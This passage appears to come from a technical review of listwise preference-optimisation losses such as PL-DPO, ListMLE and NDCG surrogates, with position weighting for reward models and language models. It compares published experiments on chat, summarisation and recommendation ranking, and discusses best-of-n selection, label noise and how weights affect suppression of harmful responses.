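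When $\beta$ is small, this is a reason to give the top of the ranking more weight. Suppose the five Moon responses were the only ones possible, the reference model wrote them equally often, and their true rewards were the scores from the first table, 2.77 down to 0. If $\beta$ were 1, the ideal model would write A 52% of the time and E 3%. If $\beta$ were 0.1, it would write A 99.9% of the time, and the order of the others would hardly matter.

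Real training is much less decisive, because the model will rarely repeat any listed response word for word and has to learn from the list what makes an answer good. It may learn more about that from the difference between B and D than from the difference between A and B. If the list is a fair sample of the model's current output, one in five of its answers resembles E at the start of training.

#### Choosing the best of several responses

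*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-n sampling as having the language model write $n$ responses and returning the one with the highest reward. This is the clearest case for favouring the top of the ranking when training the reward model, because stage 1 of ListMLE trains it to make the same choice, picking the best response from the full list. Stage 1 also lowers the scores of bad responses that the reward model overrates, since it pushes each losing response down in proportion to its exp(score).

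Reward models still often get this choice wrong. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, even the strongest one picked the best of four responses only about 49% of the time. A strong 8-billion-parameter model got about 70% of pairwise comparisons right. *RMGAP* takes this gap as evidence that reward models can't reliably pick out the best response among several. But accuracy should be lower with four responses than with two. If the best response beats each of the three others with odds of 7 to 3, the Plackett-Luce model puts it first only 44% of the time. The results show a lot of room for improvement at stage 1, but they don't show that reward models are especially bad at choosing among good responses.

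*RMGAP* also found that a purpose-built reward model beat the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model with the same underlying network. For best-of-n, it therefore seems better to use position weights when training a separate reward model than in PL-DPO.

Larger samples are more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. If it badly overrates one response in a hundred, a sample of four contains such a response 4% of the time, and a sample of 100 contains one 63% of the time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, accuracy levels off or falls at roughly 64 to 256 samples. The training data for a reward model trained on lists of five may not include the rare failures that determine which of 100 responses it ranks first.

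The language model that writes the candidates only has to get one good response into the sample. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, compare it to the first stage of a search engine, which collects promising documents for a slower, more accurate model to re-rank. If 10% of the language model's responses are correct, 50 samples contain at least one correct response 99.5% of the time. Separating A from B matters less here because the reward model can do it, and pushing B down may even do harm by removing a good alternative.

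#### A ranking as the output

Some language models output a list, such as products or search results. NDCG then directly reflects how a user reads the output, and the argument for giving the top positions more weight is the same as in search, where the extra weight helps mainly when the model can't get every position right.

#### Errors in the top labels

All these arguments depend on the training data ranking the best response first. Many lists get their order from a reward model, and the *RMGAP* results suggest that such a model may often put the wrong response first. The tested p-ListMLE weights put 58% of the total weight on the first position.

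If A and B are so close that their order in the labels is random, the push on the gap between them changes sign from list to list. At the first step, its size is 0.25 under plain PL-DPO and 1.50 with the rescaled weights, so the weights make this noise six times as large. Wu and colleagues, who design a version of PL-DPO for unreliable rankings, find it most useful when the top of the ranking contains severe errors. Haldar and colleagues avoid many near-ties by keeping only lists in which neighbouring responses have well-separated rewards.

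### The case for the bottom of the list

The worst response may be dangerous, while the others differ only in quality. For an unsafe request, A to D might be harmless answers of varying quality, while E gives working instructions for a weapon. Giving the user B instead of A would then make the answer slightly less clear, whereas giving E could lead to deaths.

Top-heavy weights still push E down, because it is a losing candidate at every stage, but how strongly depends on the weights. The next table compares E with the average of the other four responses and with D alone at the first step. The last column gives the downward push on E in the earlier example where the model has learned to put A first but still scores B, C, D and E equally.

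| Weights | E against the average of A to D | E against D | Push on E once A is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain PL-DPO) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 15, 7, 3, 1, 0, rescaled | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| First stage only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 |

The p-ListMLE weights keep three quarters of the initial separation between E and the harmless responses as a group. They do much less to separate E from D, which matters if acceptable and harmful responses are hard to tell apart. Training on the first stage alone is unsafe here because it almost stops lowering E's score once A is far ahead, even though the model still scores E the same as B, C and D.

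If the boundary between harmless and harmful responses is known, the extra weight can go there. If A, B and C are refusals and D and E are harmful answers, the boundary is at stage 3, which chooses C over D and E. Experiments by Razin and colleagues also support this placement, because pairs of refusals tended to be more similar, and so more likely to cause displacement, than pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. Ranking refusals against each other could therefore be risky as well as unimportant. The loss of Yamashita and colleagues can leave them unranked, because it adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings that fit the known comparisons.

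A related problem arises when every response in a sample is bad, because best-of-n still returns one of them. The Plackett-Luce model learns only differences between scores, so a reward model trained with it can't identify when even the top response is unacceptable, whatever the position weights. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses data in which the labeller can prefer an outside option to the responses on offer, and tests whether the reward model separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. In a ranked list, the outside option could be an extra item placed just below the last acceptable response. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses would then have its own stage, which could be given a large weight.

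A loss can also emphasise both ends of the ranking. Haldar and colleagues reward each response in proportion to the number of responses ranked below it, and penalise a response more the further it ranks below the one it is compared with. Of five responses, the best gets 40% of the total reward and the worst gets 54% of the total penalty. In the two versions that did best in their tests, the first-step pushes on A to E are in the proportions +0.80, +0.52, +0.14, −0.37 and −1.09, compared with +0.80, +0.55, +0.22, −0.28 and −1.28 for plain PL-DPO. These versions therefore start out much closer to plain PL-DPO than to p-ListMLE, even though their rank weights were chosen deliberately.

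## Experiments with language models

The cleanest test of position weights would be to train a language model twice on the same ranked lists, once with plain PL-DPO and once with decreasing weights, changing nothing else. None of the four studies described here did this. Two varied truncation, which is equivalent to giving the early stages a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The other two compared ListMLE with losses built around NDCG, which differ from ListMLE in several ways. Three studies trained models to write better responses, and one trained models to rank products, films and books.

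### Chat responses: one stage or two

Tang and Feng trained the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model ranked them. They tested the trained models on three sets of prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini to pick the better of two answers, one from the trained model and one from a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and uses an older GPT-4 as the opponent. The third set was 1,961 UltraFeedback prompts that were not in the training data.

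Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this. All the figures below are percentages.

| Training loss | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.40 | 24.76 | 23.6 | 42.51 |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.24 | 41.24 | 32.6 | 62.36 |
| SimPO | 38.84 | 44.15 | 33.5 | 50.17 |
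| Plackett-Luce, first stage | 48.08 | 41.33 | 35.6 | 64.64 |
| Plackett-Luce, first two stages | 47.69 | 40.12 | 35.8 | 64.01 |

SimPO is a pairwise method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the AlpacaEval win rate, 0.3 for the length-controlled rate and 1.0 for UltraFeedback.

Adding the second stage made very little difference. The two-stage version scored slightly lower on three of the four measures, and only the length-controlled gap of 1.2 points is large compared with its standard error. Tang and Feng write that training on the top two generally works better than training on the top one, but it did not work better here with the Plackett-Luce loss.

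The two versions correspond to position weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0. The tested p-ListMLE weights, scaled to start at 1, are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. If raising the second weight from 0 to 1 hardly matters, raising it to 0.47 probably doesn't either. Tang and Feng did not train on the full Plackett-Luce order, so their results include no plain PL-DPO run for comparison and give no direct evidence about the third and fourth weights.

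The similarity is a little surprising, since at the first step the one-stage loss pushes the second-best response down and the two-stage loss pushes it up. The results may be similar because all five responses came from the same model and resembled each other. The trained model would then have learned general differences between better and worse answers, and how the loss treated any one response would have mattered less.

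#### Length and the choice of judge

Switching from pairs to lists had a larger effect than the second stage. The first stage raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost 8 points over DPO, but the length-controlled rates are nearly equal, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. SimPO had a lower raw win rate than DPO but the highest length-controlled rate.

The advantage of lists also depends on the judge. When Tang and Feng repeated the Arena-Hard test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, DPO scored 25.9%, the one-stage loss 25.1% and the two-stage loss 24.9%. These results are indistinguishable, since their 95% intervals extend nearly 2 points on either side. Changing the judge thus removed a 3-point gain from lists, which was several times the difference between the one-stage and two-stage scores.

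#### Splitting a list into pairs

Tang and Feng also split the top-two ranking into the seven pairs it implies, four with the best response as the winner and three with the second-best, and trained DPO on each pair separately. This did much worse than the two-stage loss, although both methods used the same information. Its win rate was 38.47%, and its length-controlled win rate was 33.02%.

Position is unlikely to be the reason. At equal scores, the seven pairs push the five responses in the proportions +0.80, +0.40, −0.40, −0.40 and −0.40, which are similar to the two-stage loss's +0.80, +0.55, −0.45, −0.45 and −0.45. A more likely cause is that each prompt became seven training examples, so the model went through far more updates, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5. In the two studies that put all the pairs from a list into a single loss, pairwise training did about as well as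 ListMLE.

#### The Mallows loss at different cut-offs

Tang and Feng tested longer rankings only with their Mallows loss, which compares adjacent responses in the target ranking and penalises errors near the top more heavily. With five responses, $k=4$ uses the full order.

| Positions ranked | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.17 | 39.19 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 53.01 | 41.95 | 37.2 |
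| 3 | 52.59 | 41.05 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 51.08 | 39.92 | 37.4 |

The raw win rates are within about 2 points of each other, so they are weak evidence for stopping at two. The length-controlled rates favour $k=2$ more clearly, by 2.8 points over $k=1$ and 2.0 over the full order, while the Arena-Hard score is highest at $k=3$. With lists of three responses, using the first position alone scored higher than using the top two on both AlpacaEval measures. The standard errors don't include the variation between training runs, and Tang and Feng report only one result for each setting.

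The Mallows loss beat Plackett-Luce at $k=2$ by 5.3 points in raw win rate and 4.9 on UltraFeedback, but its emphasis on the top doesn't seem to be the main reason. With training on only the best and worst responses, the Mallows loss reached 48.71% and DPO reached 40.24%. A two-item list has only one choice to weight, so this 8.5-point gap must come from something else, such as the loss's bounded penalty for mistakes or the extra weight it gives to some prompts.

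Tang and Feng also trained Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but used only $k=2$ for their list loss. Those runs show that the method can work on other models, but not how the cut-off affects the results. Truncation also saved no time, since training on five responses took about 3.5 hours regardless of $k$.

### Summaries and dialogue: ListMLE and lambda weights

Liu and colleagues compared seven ranking losses on summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and giving helpful replies in dialogues (AnthropicHH). They trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on eight responses per prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels.

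The next table gives the percentage of cases in which each of two judges preferred the trained model's output to the dataset's reference text. One judge is the reward model that labelled the training data, and the other is PaLM 2, a separate language model.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, reward model | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
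| ListMLE | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The 95% intervals extend at most 0.8 points either side for the reward model and 1.2 for PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues also label the ListMLE row PRO, although their version lacks PRO's reward-based temperatures.

The first two rows give a rough test of whether ListMLE's strong initial push on the worst response matters. When eight responses have equal scores, ListMLE pushes the worst down 1.96 times as hard as it pushes the best up, while DPO on all pairs pushes them equally hard in opposite directions. Yet the two losses tie on TL;DR, and DPO on all pairs is only slightly ahead on AnthropicHH, with overlapping intervals. Removing the initial imbalance therefore seems to have brought little benefit, though the two losses also differ later in training.

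LiPO-λ, which weights each pair by how much swapping its two items would change DCG, does better than both. Its lead over ListMLE is clear with both judges on AnthropicHH, but only with the reward model on TL;DR. The weights combine the labels' values with discounts based on predicted positions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of position.

Liu and colleagues did not fully isolate the effect of position weighting, but their version with constant discount differences did worse than the one with full weights. This is evidence that position weighting can help when models learn to write responses, though their weights apply to pairs and depend on the model's current order, unlike the fixed stage weights of p-ListMLE.

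One loss from search that transferred poorly was a softmax loss of the ListNet type. PaLM 2 preferred the responses of the model trained with it in only 58.60% of the TL;DR comparisons and 28.87% of the AnthropicHH comparisons. The loss trains the model's first-choice probabilities to match the labels divided by their sum. The labels are average chances of winning, so with eight responses, even one that beats all the others gets a target of only about 0.23, whereas the first stage of ListMLE would give it a target of 1. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that this softmax loss suits data where most labels are zero, such as clicks.

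#### Larger models and human raters

Liu and colleagues also trained the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. With PaLM 2 as judge, LiPO-λ beat ListMLE by 1.8 points on TL;DR, up from 1.1 with the smaller model, and by 1.0 on AnthropicHH, down from 4.7.

Human raters showed a similar change on TL;DR. They compared three summaries of the same post and chose the best one or said they had no preference.

| Loss | T5-large chosen | T5-XXL chosen |
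|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 19% | 25% |
| ListMLE | 16% | 19% |
| LiPO-λ | 40% | 27% |

With the larger model, LiPO-λ was barely ahead of DPO. A larger model might get more of the ranking right under any loss, leaving less for the weights to improve, but two model sizes are too few to establish this.

Reward models ordered all the lists discussed so far. Liu and colleagues also trained T5-large on OpenAssistant, where people had ranked three responses to each of 2,600 prompts. LiPO-λ won 27.10% of the comparisons, DPO 25.48% and ListMLE 23.54%. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ led ListMLE by about five and a half prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The test is a useful check because it used human rankings, but it is too small to establish which loss is better.

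#### Longer lists

On TL;DR, most of the losses worked better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ improved reliably as the lists grew. ListMLE also did better with more than two, though not with every increase in length. This fits the idea that the extra choices in a long list can add difficulty as well as information. It does not show that position was the problem, because LiPO-λ also gives little weight to pairs with nearly equal labels anywhere in the list.

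### A smooth version of NDCG

In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained directly on a smooth approximation of NDCG. They started with nine responses per prompt, four from UltraFeedback and five from a version of Llama 3, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the two best, the two worst and four chosen at random from the rest.

Their surrogate replaces the sorted order with shares. The share $\hat P_{ij}$ is roughly the probability that response $j$ occupies position $i$. With $n$ responses and a temperature $T$,

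$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(z_{ik})}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{(n+1-2i)\,s_j - \sum_k |s_j-s_k|}{T}$$

A further scaling step makes each response's shares sum to 1 across the positions. At each position, the surrogate then averages the gains of all the responses, weighted by their shares, and multiplies the average by the position's discount. At a low temperature the shares approach 0 or 1, and the surrogate approaches NDCG.

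When the scores are almost equal, a response's share of position $i$ differs from $1/n$ by an amount proportional to $(n+1-2i)$ times its lead over the average score. Summing over positions shows that, at the first step, the push on each response is proportional to its gain minus the average gain in the list. The discount scales all the pushes by the same factor.

The comparison below shows the first pushes on five responses with labels evenly spaced from 1 to 0, scaled so that the best response gets +0.80.

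| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ListMLE | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |
| ListMLE with NDCG's discount as weights | +0.80 | +0.27 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| NDCG surrogate | +0.80 | +0.33 | −0.06 | −0.39 | −0.67 |

The surrogate therefore starts out much like ListMLE with mild position weights, so the experiment indirectly tests such weights on chat responses, although the two losses behave differently once the scores spread out.

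#### Results on two models

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. They measured how often each model's responses beat the ones it gave before preference training. The table includes win rates from a reward model that judged pairs of responses to 1,968 test prompts, and from AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Loss | Qwen, reward model | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Mistral, reward model | Mistral, AlpacaEval |
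|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 63.82 | 57.23 | 85.34 | 82.79 |
| Only pairs with the best response | 60.32 | 58.74 | 84.43 | 86.69 |
| All pairs, lambda weights | 62.30 | 58.72 | 85.11 | 86.13 |
| ListMLE | 63.03 | 57.05 | 83.79 | 83.46 |
| NDCG surrogate | 64.25 | 61.64 | 84.98 | 87.54 |

On AlpacaEval, the surrogate beats ListMLE by 4.6 points for Qwen and 4.1 for Mistral. With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so the advantage is probably real. When the reward model is the judge, the advantage is only 1.2 points for both models. If mild position weights account for part of the gain, they seem to raise win rates more when GPT-4 Turbo judges answers on AlpacaEval than when the reward model judges answers to prompts like those used in training.

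The pairwise losses show the same contrast more clearly. Training only on pairs that include the best response is a pairwise counterpart of keeping only the first stage. Compared with weighting all pairs equally, it lowers the reward model's score and raises the AlpacaEval score for both language models. Lambda weights have the same effect. Scores from ArmoRM, the model that labelled the data, show the same pattern as the other reward model's scores in every case, while scores on MT-Bench, an 80-question test that GPT-4 Turbo also judged, show the same pattern as AlpacaEval.

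Some of the individual differences are small, but the direction is the same in all 16 comparisons. Emphasising the best response seems to have helped on the general benchmarks and hurt slightly on prompts similar to the training data. The experiment does not show why, because the benchmarks differ in both questions and judge, and GPT-4 Turbo's preferences about length or style could be responsible. Liu and colleagues found that lambda weights did better than equal weights with every judge, but their advantage with reward models did not carry over to this setting.

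#### Is NDCG the right target?

When Zhao and colleagues lowered the temperature to make the surrogate approximate NDCG more closely, performance tended to fall. They suggest two reasons. The first is that lists often contain several good responses with similar labels, and forcing these into a strict order can make some of them less likely. The second is that a more accurate surrogate has more flat regions, where the gradient vanishes. Either way, we cannot conclude from the surrogate's success that NDCG is the right goal for a chat model.

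They also replaced the exponential gain, $2^r-1$, with the label, and the results barely changed. This is weak evidence about steep gains, because the labels lie between 0 and 1, where the two functions never differ by more than 0.09. Removing the scaling step had a much larger effect, lowering Qwen's win rate from 64.25% to 57.32% with the reward model as judge. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst loss functions in the table, so implementation details can matter more than the choice of loss.

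The published version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025), reports that NDCG-based losses improve ranking accuracy more than losses based on the Bradley-Terry model. This supports using NDCG when the model has to sort responses, but a model that sorts responses more accurately does not necessarily write better ones.

### Ranking products, films and books

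Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to rank 20 candidates for film recommendation (MovieLens), book recommendation (Goodreads) and product search (Shopping Queries). In the recommendation tests, the correct answer was the item the user most recently chose, and the other 19 candidates were picked at random. In product search, each product had one of four relevance ratings.

The experiments compared training on the first stage alone, on the full order, and on the first $k$ stages, where $k$ varied with the query. A fourth version, here called the cut-off list, also removed the items below position $k$ from the denominators, so they no longer counted as losing candidates. The "first" columns give the share of lists in which the model put the correct item first.

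| Loss | Films, first | Films, NDCG@10 | Books, first | Books, NDCG@10 | Products, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.5368 | 0.7369 | 0.4842 | 0.7083 | 0.7480 |
| Full order | 0.5474 | 0.7463 | 0.4859 | 0.7205 | 0.7529 |
| Cut-off list | 0.5474 | 0.7493 | 0.4992 | 0.7182 | 0.7521 |
| Truncation, adaptive $k$ | 0.5579 | 0.7620 | 0.5042 | 0.7272 | 0.7631 |

Adaptive truncation is best in every column. The losses here can be compared directly as position weights, since truncation and the full order use the same likelihood and differ only in which stages count. However, the choice of $k$ complicates this because it also affects which items occupy the top positions.

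The film results come from very few users. The reported shares are all multiples of 1/95, which fits a test set of about a tenth of MovieLens's 943 users. Truncation therefore put the right film first for 53 users, compared with 52 for the full order and 51 for the first stage alone. The book figures fit a test set of 601 users, where truncation was correct for 303 and the full order for 292. Product search had roughly 2,200 test queries, so its improvement of 0.010 in NDCG@10 is better supported, though Cai and colleagues report no error bars.

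#### What the order below position 1 contains

In the recommendation data, only one item has positive feedback, so the other 19 have no true order. To build the training order, Cai and colleagues took the $k$ candidates that the language model had scored highest before preference training, then sorted them by their labels. Positions 2 to $k$ therefore reflect the model's earlier scores. Training on these positions may help preserve useful knowledge, but it doesn't test whether people's preferences there deserve more weight.

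In product search, the order below position 1 carries real information, but with 20 products and four possible ratings, many products must be tied. Truncation discards much of the arbitrary order among ties, as top-heavy weights probably did on MS MARCO. However, it also treats a relevant product as a losing candidate if the language model scores it below the threshold.

Comparing the cut-off list with truncation helps separate the effect of the lower items' presence from the effect of their order. The cut-off list scored about 0.01 lower in NDCG@10 on all three datasets, so the lower items seem useful as examples of what not to put at the top, even when their order isn't worth learning. Part of the difference may instead come from cases where $k=1$, when the cut-off list leaves no choice to train on but truncation still has the first stage.

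#### Adaptive cut-offs, training order and model size

On MovieLens, Cai and colleagues also compared fixed cut-offs with the adaptive one.

| Cut-off | Right film first | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5368 | 0.7062 | 0.7369 |
| 3 | 0.5579 | 0.7279 | 0.7574 |
| 5 | 0.5474 | 0.7251 | 0.7526 |
| 7 | 0.5474 | 0.7258 | 0.7469 |
| 10 | 0.5474 | 0.7229 | 0.7463 |
| Adaptive | 0.5579 | 0.7361 | 0.7620 |

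The best fixed cut-off was three, but the differences between three, five and seven are tiny for a sample of 95 users. A cut-off of 10 gives exactly the same results as the full order on all five measures that Cai and colleagues report. Either the later stages had no visible effect on this test set, or both rows come from the same run.

The order in which the training lists were presented mattered about as much as truncation. On Goodreads, going from small $k$ to large $k$ raised NDCG@10 from 0.7272 to 0.7353, a gain of 0.008, which is slightly larger than the 0.007 that truncation gained over the full order. Going from large to small gave 0.7239. On MovieLens, starting with small $k$ added only 0.002.

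Truncation also gave a higher NDCG@10 than the full order in three smaller language models, with between 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Because the result held in all four models, it is less likely to be due to a lucky training run, but all four were tested on the same small set of film users.

### Are the lower ranks noisier?

Noise at the bottom of the list would be a good reason to give the later stages less weight. Tang and Feng suggest that this noise exists, as do Cai and colleagues, but neither group measured it.

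Cai and colleagues attribute the noise to users' limited attention, which is plausible for clicks and purchases, but their noise experiment does not test this explanation. They randomly swapped the scores of two candidates before choosing the top $k$, and performance stayed fairly stable for up to four swaps. With 20 candidates and $k=3$, a random swap changes which items are in the top three only 27% of the time. The experiment shows some tolerance for mistakes in choosing the top items, but not how reliable the order is at each position.

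Tang and Feng suggest noise as one possible reason why their results stopped improving after $k=2$. Another possible reason is the form of the Mallows loss. At $k=2$, it compares the second-best response with each of the three below it. At $k=4$, it compares only adjacent responses in the ranking, so it no longer compares the second-best response with the two worst. These comparisons are probably among the easiest to label correctly, and losing them could explain the later decline even if the full ranking were perfectly accurate.

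In one experiment, however, Zhao and colleagues changed their surrogate to count only the top four of eight positions, and Qwen's win rate fell from 64.25% to 61.92% with the reward model as judge. It also fell at a second setting of $\beta$ and with ArmoRM as judge. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so this is modest evidence that the lower positions contained useful information.

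Rankings from a reward model also give less reason to expect noise at the bottom. The reward model scores every response, however bad, and applies the same computation to each. If its errors are equally large for all responses, the order is least reliable where neighbouring responses are closest in quality. If the quality of five responses follows a normal distribution, the average gaps between neighbours, from top to bottom, are 0.67, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67 standard deviations, so the top and bottom pairs are equally easy to order and the middle pairs are hardest. With eight responses, the gaps at both ends are almost twice as large as the one in the middle.

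A good chat model may also write many acceptable responses and an occasional very bad one. The largest quality gap would then be at the bottom of the ranking, and the order of the best responses would be the least reliable part. Steep position weights would put most of the training signal on that part. This is a realistic concern, because Zhao and colleagues observe that many of their lists contain several good responses with similar labels.

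Having two independent judges rank the same lists would show how often they agree at each position. One could also estimate the damping factors of Benter's model from the rankings, as Gormley and Murphy did with Irish voters. None of the four studies did either.
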